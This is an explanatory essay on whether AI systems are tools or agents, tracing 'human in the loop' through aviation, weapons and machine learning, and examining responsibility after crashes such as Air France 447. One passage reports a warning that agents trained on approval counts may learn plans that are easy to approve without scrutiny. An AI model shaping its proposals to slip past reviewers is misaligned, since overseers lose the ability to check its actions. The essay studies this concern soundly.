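# AI as a tool or as an agent, and the human in the loop

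## Where the words "tool", "agent" and "human in the loop" come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in decisions that people used to make alone, in hospitals, armies and software companies. Some people describe these systems as tools that people use for their own purposes, while others describe at least some of them as agents that act towards goals. The phrase "human in the loop" refers to the usual safeguard, in which a person checks what the machine proposes before it takes effect. These terms are older than the present systems and still carry assumptions from their original uses.

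Suppose a radiologist opens a chest scan on which software has already drawn a box around a pale spot in the left lung and printed "probable nodule" beside it. The radiologist agrees or disagrees, then writes and signs the report, and nothing happens to the patient until it is signed. Described as a tool, the software is like a very good magnifying glass. The radiologist sets the purpose (to find out what is wrong with this patient), makes the judgement and is responsible for the report. Philosophers call the general view instrumentalism, which holds that a technology is a means to ends that people set and has no ends of its own. The radiologist is the reviewer, the person who accepts, changes or rejects what the system proposes, and is also a human in the loop because the proposal takes effect only after that review.

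Now suppose the hospital also asks the software to follow up abnormal scans. The software fetches the patient's older images, compares them, drafts a letter to the family doctor and books a second scan. Engineers call such a system an AI agent, meaning software that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. It is usually built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Calling software an AI agent doesn't imply that it is an agent in the philosophical sense. People who adopt the agentic framing think "acting towards a goal" best describes some of these systems, whether or not the systems have minds.

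On *The Daily Show*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replied that AI is a tool, because an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on its own conduct, which current machines cannot do. The tool view is old, and Margaryan quotes the Russian philosopher Berdyaev, who wrote in 1933 that technology had always been "a means, a tool". Margaryan associates the phrase "human in the loop" with a rival view of AI as a collaborator, in which person and machine both count as agents, whereas a person using a tool is "at the helm". A strict defender of the tool view could therefore object that "in the loop" already treats the machine too much like an agent, and the history of the phrase gives that objection some support.

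### The pilot as part of a circuit

"Loop" is a term from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. A pilot holding an altitude does much the same. If the altimeter reads low, the pilot pulls back on the stick and then reads the altimeter again. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes basic flying skill in these terms, as a response to the gap between the state of the aircraft and the state the pilot wants. By the 1970s aerospace engineers were writing equations for the pilot as a component of the control system. In this usage, "man in the loop" meant that the control loop ran through a person, not that the person was checking the machine.

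Autopilots removed the need for a person at that point in the circuit. They hold a course more steadily than people do and for much longer. Cummings notes that people find it very hard to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Designers who still wanted a pilot on board now justified it by pointing to rare emergencies. In 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 lost its engines, and the captain judged that ditching in the Hudson River was the best option left. The flight computer trimmed the aircraft and calculated its ideal glide speed, which pilots find difficult to maintain by hand. In the same year, ice in the sensors of Air France Flight 447 gave its pilots false readings. They could not work out what was happening, and the aircraft crashed.

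In both cockpits, the human in the loop was there to prevent a harm that the automation could not prevent. Cummings writes that many control engineers regard the person as "a mere disturbance in the system" and would rather design the person out, while others tolerate a person because regulations require one or because something improbable may happen. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators in this position lose the skills they will need in an emergency.

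### Licklider's division of labour

In 1951 a US committee preparing for a national air traffic control system listed what machines do better (speed, consistency, literal memory) and what people do better (judgement, coping with variation). An engineer with such a list may be tempted to replace people in every task that machines do better. In computing, Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) gave a more hopeful account of the partnership, in which people and computers would think together.

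The starting point was a simple experiment in 1957, in which Licklider, the only subject, tried to record what a technical person does during the hours set aside for thinking. About 85 per cent of the time went on preparing to think by finding, converting and plotting data. In one case Licklider had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, each of which had measured the noise differently. After spending hours making the figures comparable, Licklider needed only seconds to see what they showed. Licklider had also been choosing which problems to attempt by how convenient the clerical work would be.

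So the computer should take over the clerical part. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The machine would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It might also evaluate suggested courses of action or look for patterns, but it would have "a clearly secondary status" there. People would also step in, like the pilot, when something very improbable happened. People now assume a similar division of labour when they call a language model a tool.

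Licklider did not think it described the systems of 1960, however. Older machines had extended the human arm or eye, and the operator supplied the initiative and the direction. In the large computerised control centres of the day, designers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left the operators whatever the machine could not manage. In such systems, Licklider wrote, "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped." The word "loop" does not appear in the paper, though Margaryan and others have since retold the worry in those terms. It is a serious worry for the tool picture because the two arrangements look alike from the outside. A visitor watching a person approve things at a screen could not easily tell whether the machine is serving the person's purpose or the person is filling a gap in the automation.

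Licklider also wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He accepted that machines might one day outdo the human brain at most of its work, and that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. He observed that a computer has to be given every step, while a person can be given just a goal. Early research was already trying to get computers to work from goals. The AI agents of 2026 do so routinely, which is a large part of why the word "agent" now seems natural to so many people who would never have applied it to a spreadsheet.

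### Ten levels of automation

Engineers wanted names for the levels of automation between a machine that does nothing and one that does everything. The best-known list grew out of Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which studied vehicles with mechanical arms that an operator steers from a distance. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot to do it alone, so the practical problem was how much to hand over to the computer and when. The scale has ten levels, starting at level 1, where the computer gives no help. Four of the higher levels matter most here, and the scan can illustrate them.

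| Level | What the computer does | In the case of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Proposes a second scan, which the radiologist may arrange |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Books the second scan when the radiologist clicks "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Books the scan in ten minutes unless the radiologist stops it |
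| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Books the scan, with no radiologist involved |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. The machine may propose the same thing at both levels, and the person may have the same power to refuse. But if the radiologist is called away before answering, the booking goes through at level 6 and not at level 5.

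A weakness of the original scale was that it treated a whole job as one decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Designers could then set a level of automation for each stage. With the scan, the software may do almost all of the analysis while the radiologist still chooses the treatment. The system would rank low on the scale if judged only by who makes the final decision, even though the software has already directed the radiologist's attention to one spot among thousands. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and a person can keep full authority over a decision while relying on information that a machine has selected.

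The scale spread well beyond undersea work. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's design guidance, includes a list of levels. Critics object that the levels imply the person loses whatever control the machine gains, and that they offer little on real collaboration. Cummings accepts the point but defends the scale as a shared language for people who would otherwise have none. That is a fair view of its use, since the scale sorts arrangements by who may act and when but doesn't measure how well anyone is paying attention.

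### Permission to use force

Weapons designers kept the human operator but gave the role a different purpose, because a gun that finds its own targets, unlike an autopilot, raises the question of who gave permission. *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard law clinic as part of a case for banning fully autonomous weapons, sets out the standard terms. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can do both without any human involvement. The US Air Force had already predicted that people would increasingly move from "in" to "on" the loop.

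These terms come from a different debate, so they fit the ten levels only roughly. "In the loop" covers the levels up to 5, where nothing happens unless a person acts. "On the loop" begins at level 6. If there is still time to stop the action, it can also cover level 7, where the computer acts and then always informs the person. The person is out of the loop by level 10, and in practice nearly so at levels 8 and 9, where the computer informs the person only on request or when its program determines that it should.

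Real weapons are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun detects people in the border zone and waits for a soldier's command to fire, so a human is clearly in the loop, although an engineering journal reported that the gun also has an automatic mode. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, recommends a response to an operator, who must decide at once or the interception fails. The hardest case is C-RAM, a US system that shoots down incoming mortar rounds. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies each target. The military analyst Peter Singer says the operator can only veto, and has half a second to do so. The first account puts C-RAM at level 5 and the second at level 6, but the difference may matter little when the operator has so little time.

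Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervisor had too little chance to supervise. This broad definition helped the organisation's campaign, but the reasoning does not depend on the campaign's success. Official terms differed. A 2012 US directive called on-the-loop weapons "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems", and its broader term "autonomous weapon system" covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

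### Labels, corrections and the merged phrase

In machine learning, the human in the loop is closer to a teacher. A program that finds nodules is trained on many scans on which doctors have marked the nodules by hand, and it is adjusted until its marks agree with theirs. Developers can then pick out the scans on which the program is least certain, ask doctors to label them, and train it again. Later, when a radiologist deletes a wrong box from the screen, that correction may become another training example. This loop is part of building the system, and each cycle may take weeks. A mistake by the program during training harms no patient and helps the developers decide what to ask doctors about next.

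The phrase "human in the loop" has thus covered three different jobs, those of a pilot, a soldier and a labeller. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that all three now fall to the ordinary user of an AI agent, who must prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise important actions, as with weapons, and whose responses may also be used to train the next model. The paper is arguing against current agents and gives this history in a single sentence, but the older documents support it. Its general definition is correspondingly broad, with people taking part by "providing feedback, validating output, making decisions, or labeling data". Almost any contact between a person and a system would qualify. A company, or a legislator drafting a duty of human oversight, can therefore promise a human in the loop without deciding which of these jobs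 the human is supposed to do.

The jobs require different things of a person. Suppose a programmer has set an AI agent to tidy a large project, and after forty steps the agent asks whether it may delete a folder. The programmer clicks "yes". To catch a mistake, the programmer would have to know what is in the folder and what the agent has been doing. Authorising the deletion requires only the right to approve it, and any click supplies a training signal. A tired programmer who has stopped reading the requests can therefore give a valid authorisation that is worthless as a check. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if the developers count approvals as successes, training can favour plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

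Calling both the radiologist and the programmer a "human in the loop" also hides a difference between them. Judging scans was already the radiologist's job when the software arrived, whereas the programmer turned to the agent to be spared the work and is now expected to supervise the agent.

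## What calling AI a tool assumes about intent and responsibility

When a radiologist signs a report on a scan that software has already marked, most people would say that the software helped and the radiologist decided. Instrumentalism makes this look like a single idea. In fact it combines several claims, and someone can accept some of them while rejecting others. Applied to AI, they are:

1. The user sets the end.
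2. The tool has no intentions of its own.
3. The tool is neutral between ends, and serves a bad purpose as readily as a good one.
4. The user can judge the result.
5. Responsibility for the result therefore stays with people.

Calling AI a tool suggests that the user is responsible for the result because no one else could be. When a nail goes in crooked, the hammer has no intentions, and the carpenter chose the nail and can see the mistake, so only the carpenter can be responsible. It is harder to rule out everyone but the user with AI, because more people contribute to the result and the user often sees less of how it was produced.

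### The instrumental definition

People commonly describe technology as a means to an end and as a human activity. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, the philosopher Heidegger held that the two descriptions belong together, since setting ends and finding the means to them is a human activity. He called the pair the "instrumental and anthropological definition of technology" and thought it undeniably correct, for modern technology as well as older devices. A radar station is more complex than a weather vane, but people build both for purposes they already have. A defender of the tool view can say the same of a language model, which is more complex still.

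Heidegger thought the definition of technology as a means was correct but missed what technology essentially is, because modern technology changes how people see the world. In his terms, a definition is correct if it picks out something relevant about a thing. He also observed that people who think of technology as a means will treat every problem with it as a problem of handling it properly, and will want mastery all the more as it threatens to escape their control. Putting a human in the loop is a response of that sort, because it adds a person to the controls without changing the idea of the machine as a means.

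The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Critical Theory of Technology*, calls the same view "instrumental theory" and describes it as the dominant view of modern governments. It holds that technology is "neutral", a word Feenberg finds people using in four senses: a technology is indifferent to the ends it serves, it works the same way under any political system, the causal knowledge behind it is true everywhere, and the same standard, efficiency, applies to it in any country or period. On this view, moral or religious values can limit a technology, making it less efficient, but they can't change what counts as good technology. If a hospital made radiologists read each scan before they saw the software's marks, an instrumental theorist would count the extra minutes as efficiency lost to caution, and would find it odd to call the delay part of what makes the system good.

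The argument about responsibility needs only the claim that a means is neutral between ends. Feenberg rejects even that claim, arguing that designs embody the values of the people who control them. Some defenders of the tool view also doubt it. Margaryan, for example, cites a description of AI as "a bearer of ideologies" and warns against depending on the logic that such tools encode. So AI could still be a tool even if critics show that it is not neutral.

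### Why acting is supposed to require intentions

The claim that tools have no intentions matters because philosophers usually define action in terms of intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out the standard account, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. An event is someone's action only if it is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on the light and so alert a burglar you didn't know was there. You meant only to turn on the light, but alerting the burglar is still something you did, because it was the same event as turning on the light or followed from it.

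The standard theory adds that an event is intentional when the right mental states (beliefs, desires and intentions) cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the other man to fall, but the climber did not let go intentionally and, on this theory, did not act at all.

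A radiologist books the second scan because they want to know whether the spot is growing and believe another picture will show this. If the software books the scan by itself, the booking is the software's action only if the software also has a desire and a belief that cause the booking. Otherwise the booking is an event in a machine, like a boiler switching on. It can still be part of a person's action, as alerting the burglar was. If a radiologist clicks "yes" and so books the wrong patient, booking the wrong patient is something the radiologist did, though unintentionally. The tool view depends on tracing consequences back through the machine to a person who did something on purpose. Whether that person is also to blame depends on what they knew and could control.

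The theory requires an agent to have certain kinds of mental states, so anyone who uses it to exclude AI must also show that AI systems lack them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who require real internal states that represent the world find it "far from obvious" whether artificial systems have any. Those who attribute beliefs wherever doing so predicts behaviour see no obvious obstacle to attributing them to artificial systems, and some accounts of agency do not require mental states at all. Davidson thought that only people had the relevant attitudes, because having them required competence in a language. In 1982 that test excluded machines as well as animals. Anyone who used it to exclude language models now would have to explain why their fluent conversation does not amount to competence, and there are arguments that it does not.

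Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, is more certain that AI systems are not agents. Rehak defines agency as requiring an intention of one's own, an internal picture of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems don't meet this definition, Rehak argues, because their purposes come from outside and their behaviour is deterministic, apart from randomness that developers add deliberately. But having a purpose that comes from outside doesn't rule out agency, since an employee who follows a manager's instructions also gets the goal from outside and still acts. And if responsibility is part of the definition of agency, it is circular to argue that AI can't be responsible because it isn't an agent.

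Margaryan's definition is also demanding, since it requires an agent to be able to reflect on its own conduct. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar capacity, caring about one's own motives, to separate persons from other agents. A dog digging for a bone would probably fail Margaryan's test, though many philosophers would say the dog is acting. Current AI may well fail it too, which would show that AI is not an agent of the human kind but leave open whether it is a simpler kind of agent.

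### What the defenders want to protect

Margaryan rejects framing AI as a collaborator because collaboration requires partners of similar status who can both bear responsibility. Framing AI as a competitor takes agency away from people and gives it to machines, or in practice to whoever designs and controls them. Margaryan also cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build AI as intelligent tools that help people flourish rather than as proxies for human agency.

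The word "should" makes Ober and Tasioulas's claim a recommendation about how to build AI. Margaryan likewise writes that AI should "remain firmly under human control". Ordinary tools such as hammers need no such recommendation. If developers have to take care to make AI a tool, they could also fail to, and it would then be false to call AI a tool, even though the recommendation would be sound.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman offers a way to follow the recommendation, which he calls human-centred AI. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and aims for designs that are high on both. The ten levels of automation run along a single line, so a designer who reads them literally will expect to lose human control as automation increases. A digital camera is high on both axes. It sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture, while the photographer chooses the subject,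 frames it and decides when to press the button. The photographer has more control over the picture than someone struggling with a manual camera, because the automation handles the parts that used to go wrong.

The camera shows that automation and control can rise together. But photographers can see the picture at once and take another if it is bad. When the software puts no box on a scan, a radiologist has to read the scan to find out whether the lung is clear or the software has missed something. High control in Shneiderman's sense therefore depends on the user being able to judge the result, and designers can make that easier in some jobs than in others.

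Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, also defends the word "tool", but on the grounds that it is fairer to the people behind AI. Programmers get credit and pay for writing ordinary software such as Photoshop, and designers for what they make with it. AI usually also depends on workers who label the examples it learns from. Sarkar mentions workers in Kenya who earned less than two dollars an hour training the filters that keep toxic text out of ChatGPT. Researchers who call the system a collaborator give the machine credit for these people's labour. By December 2022 Google Scholar had indexed more than 2,250 papers containing the phrase "human-AI collaboration". Sarkar points out that nobody speaks of carpenter-hammer collaboration, and argues that so-called human-AI collaboration is really a "distanced and disguised" collaboration between humans.

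The nodule detector fits this description well. Doctors marked the scans that trained it, so the box on the screen partly reflects their judgement. This is a good reason to avoid the word "collaborator" but a weaker reason to prefer "tool", since people who use a hammer don't usually think about who made it. Sarkar's own account of credit for tools includes the maker and the user but leaves out the people who labelled the data. Sarkar also argued that AI was unlike a human colleague because language models learned only from text, but expected this to change. Leading models now learn from images and sound as well, though this doesn't affect the argument about labour.

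### Responsibility without neutrality, or without tools

The philosopher Deborah Johnson keeps responsibility with people but rejects the idea that the machine is neutral. Johnson argues that computer systems are not moral agents, because they form no intentions to act, but that they are moral entities, because designers have built purposes into them. The outcome therefore depends on the designer's intentions and the system's behaviour as well as the user's intentions. For example, somebody decided how suspicious a spot on a scan must look before the software draws a box around it. A low threshold gives the radiologist many false alarms, while a high one causes the software to miss faint tumours. That choice affects every patient, and the radiologist may not know who made it.

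Giving up neutrality in this way adds to human responsibility, because the designer is now responsible too. It also makes the word "user" less clear. Rehak attributes the purposes of AI systems to the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy them. A hospital and its radiologist are both users of the detector, but the hospital may have bought it to get through more scans per day, while the radiologist wants to find out what is wrong with one patient.

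In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) depart even further from the tool view. They take from Heidegger the idea that a tool is bound to a purpose and gets its meaning when a person applies it to a problem. They argue that this no longer describes the general-purpose models that a few large companies supply, since some of these models can call on other digital services without a person in between. They conclude that officials who work with such systems are not simply using tools, yet they hold that only people can be responsible for the consequences.

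Schmitz and Bryson's argument against holding AI responsible is about how penalties work and has little to do with consciousness. Organisations hold people responsible through penalties, which work because people reliably mind losing a job, a rank or years of their lives. An engineer can write a program that responds to penalties and remove the response the next day, along with any memory of the penalty. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had suggested that people could censure a misbehaving program by modifying or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this is like swatting a fly, which stops the fly without holding it responsible. They would class AI with a ministry's procedures and filing systems, which greatly affect what officials can do, though nobody blames them for it.

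This argument assumes that the point of holding anyone responsible is to maintain or improve how a society runs. A reader who thinks blame is about what a wrongdoer deserves would need a different reason to excuse the machine, and might have to reconsider whether it has a mind. The argument is strong as it stands for a hospital or a ministry that needs to know whom to discipline.

### The responsibility gap

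All these defenders assume that there is some person to take responsibility. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some machines there is no such person. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. But when a machine learns from experience, its maker and operator cannot in principle predict its behaviour, and Matthias concluded that they therefore can't be morally responsible or liable for it. Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, meaning harms for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame.

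Suppose the hospital's detector keeps learning from the radiologists' corrections. One winter it processes many scans of patients with pneumonia, and the radiologists delete the boxes it draws around faint shadows that are only infection. By spring the detector has stopped marking such shadows. Then one such shadow turns out to be a tumour, and a radiologist who has come to rely on the boxes passes the scan as clear. The engineers could not have predicted this from their code, and the radiologists who deleted the boxes made no mistake. The radiologist who passed the scan is the obvious person to blame, but they may have had ninety seconds to look at it, and the software may have worked well for them for months.

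Matthias's conclusion depends on what a person has to predict to be responsible. Dog owners can't predict whom their dog will bite, or when, but they know that dogs bite, and people hold them responsible for keeping the dog on a lead. Similarly, the engineers knew that a system which learns from corrections can learn the wrong thing, even if they couldn't have predicted the error with faint shadows. They could have frozen the detector after testing it, or tested it again each month on a fixed set of tumours. If they did neither, they are to blame for ordinary negligence.

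If they did both and the tumour was still missed, some of the gap remains, though it may be a gap only in blame. Being to blame for a harm, owing the patient an explanation and having a duty to prevent the next case are three different things. A hospital can owe the explanation and have the duty even when nobody in it has done anything wrong. Matthias's argument is strongest for blame, which requires knowledge and control, and much weaker for duties that a hospital can accept in advance.

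Responsibility can also be hard to assign when the machine does not learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes systems in which people and machines share tasks and affect one another, which makes it hard to connect any one person with the harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about this in 1996 as "the problem of many hands". Her other barriers to accountability also arise without machines that learn: bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it.

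### The crash of Air France Flight 447

After a disaster, people usually find someone to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system. The operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash.

One of Elish's main cases is Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, in which the pilot's stick sends signals to a computer that moves the control surfaces. In its usual mode, which Airbus calls Normal Law, the computer overrides any movement of the stick that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. If the computer loses information it needs, the aircraft switches to Alternate Law, and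 the pilots fly without that protection. Three pilots took turns in the two seats. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, watching the systems more than flying by hand.

Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without these readings the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft went into Alternate Law and an alarm sounded. Another alarm showed that the aircraft had left its planned altitude. One of the junior pilots pulled the stick back to climb, possibly by instinct, and a few seconds later a synthetic voice announced a stall. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose their lift. Pilots recover by pointing the nose down. The angle should have been around 3 degrees, and a stall begins at about 10, but the pilot kept pulling back until it reached 23.

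The other junior pilot tried to take over. On this aircraft neither pilot could feel through the stick what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, as if the correction had caused the problem. The senior pilot had returned to the cockpit by then but could not resolve the confusion either. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

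The French investigators named several causes, including the systems' feedback and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, who had lost "cognitive control" of the situation. Further down, the reports mentioned that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish traces the emphasis on the pilots partly to aviation rules. In the United States, a federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over control with the specified warning, so if the aircraft then crashes, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

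The pilots made a mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information and time to recover. That makes the case a better test of the tool view. The pilots wanted to reach Paris and the computer had no aims of its own, as instrumentalism requires. Their ability to judge what was happening failed, and the aircraft's design, their training and years of watching an autopilot had all helped to weaken it. The regulation nevertheless assigns responsibility as if the pilot's judgement were always available.

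Elish describes how the press and the public assign blame, mainly in America, and chose the cases to illustrate a pattern. One exception is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its screen showed the technicians that no dose had been delivered. The manufacturer was blamed. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when there had been time to investigate, and because the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when the news is fresh and they could, in theory, have stepped in.

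### Gaps as badly assigned duties

Blame for the Flight 447 crash eventually shifted to Air France and Airbus. A French court acquitted both companies in April 2023, finding some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). On 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

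The acquittal shows that a responsibility gap can open without a learning machine, since the court found fault but could not establish that it caused the deaths. The conviction supports the main reply to Matthias and Elish, which is that such gaps come from badly assigned duties. The appeals judges held responsible the two organisations that had built, bought and operated the aircraft, and did not need to decide whether an autopilot has intentions. However, the conviction took almost seventeen years, and the automation on the A330 did not learn from data. A court might find causation even harder to establish for a detector that had changed its own behaviour over a winter.

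Schmitz and Bryson give the most general version of the reply. They use the term "ethics sink" for cases where people hide a responsibility gap by treating something that can't be responsible, such as an AI system, as if it were. They argue that ethics sinks result from decisions about the technology and the institution that uses it. An institution can avoid them by keeping clear lines of human accountability, making sure the people who work with an AI system can verify that it works, and keeping AI out of places where it would damage the institution's purpose. Johnson similarly argues that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on the practices people set up around a technology, not on its complexity alone.

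Another of Elish's cases fits this reply. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The Volvo's own safety features, which might have braked in time, were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver may have been looking down, which would also have been a failure. But someone had decided to disable those features and to leave one person watching a car that mostly drove itself, and a company can record and answer for such decisions.

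The reply is weakest on verification. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can check a system's work without understanding how it works internally, and give the example of software that highlights the disputed points in two documents. An official can easily confirm that a highlighted point is in dispute, but to confirm that the software has missed nothing, the official must read both documents in full, which is the work the software was meant to save. An organisation may therefore clearly assign the duty to verify to a named person who has no time to do it, which would create a new moral crumple zone.

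Even so, the reply is right that a responsibility gap does not show that the machine is an agent. A landslide can kill people without anyone being at fault, and that does not make the landslide an agent. Even if the machine were an agent, that would not release the people around it from responsibility. A hospital that hires a temporary doctor is still responsible for whom it hired and how it supervised them, even though the doctor is an agent with intentions.

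### Which premises can fail alone

The premises of the tool view are therefore more independent than the word "tool" suggests. Each of the first four can be false while a human is still responsible, though it may be a different person.

| Premise | How it could fail | Who would still be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets the end | The hospital or the vendor chose the purpose | Whoever chose it |
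| The tool has no intentions | A system proves to have beliefs and goals that cause what it does | Those who deploy and supervise it, as with an employee |
| The tool is neutral | Designers built a preference into it | The designers, more than before |
| The user can judge the result | The system is too fast or too hard to check | Those who arranged the review |

The premise about intentions makes the least difference to the radiologist, though it gets most of the attention in arguments over whether AI is a tool or an agent. Even if the detector had beliefs, the radiologist would still have to sign the report, and the hospital would still have to decide how many scans to assign. The premise that the user can judge the result matters far more to the person in the loop. If radiologists can't tell when the software is wrong, their signatures no longer show that anyone has checked, and blaming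 them repeats what happened to the pilots. The hospital remains responsible either way, because it chose the software and set the pace of the work.

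## The case for calling AI an agent

Under the standard theory of action, an event counts as an action if beliefs and desires caused it, and philosophers have not settled whether software has either. People who call AI an agent mostly rely on weaker tests, which are based on what a system does and leave open whether it has a mind. A machine can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Agency without a mind

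In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, you treat it as rational. You work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs. Dennett's usual example is a chess computer. No opponent can follow its calculations, but one who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

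The intentional stance is worth taking only where it helps predict what a system will do. Dennett observed that saying a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing you didn't already know. The stance is more useful for the hospital's follow-up software. If the scanner is closed for repairs on the day the software would normally choose, a clerk who assumes that the software is trying to get the patient scanned soon will expect it to look for another day or another scanner. The clerk will usually be right, without having read any code.

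Dennett held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block had already given a reason to doubt this in 1981. He described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a fixed length and looks each one up. Someone taking the stance could predict its replies as well as a thoughtful person's, though the machine does no thinking. If Block is right, we can predict a machine's behavior this way and learn nothing about what is going on inside it. The agentic framing is compatible with this, since it requires only that the description fits.

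Radiologists have a more practical reason for caution, since the intentional stance assumes that the system is rational. A language model may refer to an earlier scan that doesn't exist, and nobody would predict this by asking what a rational assistant would do. The design stance helps here because it considers how the model was built, and developers trained it to produce likely text.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders left beliefs out altogether. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they treated a system as a set of possible states with rules that take it from one state to the next. They called it an agent if it met three criteria:

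- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings affect each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a direct prompt from outside.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A vending machine is interactive, but it waits for a coin, and yesterday's sales don't alter its rules.

Whether a system meets the criteria depends on how much the observer can see. Floridi and Sanders discuss MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and coloured beads in the early 1960s. After each game the operator adds beads for moves that led to a win and removes them for moves that led to a loss. Someone who sees only the moves, over many games, sees a player that learns, while someone who can look into the boxes sees a fixed procedure for moving beads. At that level of detail the machine isn't adaptable and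 so isn't an agent.

AI agents built on language models raise the same difficulty. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that developers usually freeze the model before they deploy it. The "memory" described in official guidance is software that retrieves stored text and adds it to the model's input. When an agent stops repeating a mistake, it may therefore seem to a user to have adapted, although the model is the same and only its input is longer. The hospital detector that kept learning from radiologists' corrections has a better claim to adaptability, although hardly anyone would call it an agent.

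The oddity arises because the three criteria don't mention goals. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) add a fourth criterion, that goals guide the system's behaviour. They accept that people supply the goal, as long as the system can break it into steps. If asked to manage a meeting, for example, it schedules the participants, sets an agenda and follows up afterwards without a prompt for each step.

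In other accounts, agency is a matter of degree. In 2002 the German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer proposed three levels that apply to both people and machines. At the lowest level, a thing acts if it changes what happens. At the middle level, it also selects among options as circumstances change, so it could have acted otherwise. At the highest level, observers explain what it does by ascribing intentions to it. The box on the scan reaches the lowest level because it changes where the radiologist looks. Software that chooses between booking a second scan and writing to the family doctor reaches the middle level. A radiologist signing the fortieth routine report of the day may also be acting at that level. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer concluded that people and machines often share an action, and that researchers should study how they divide it.

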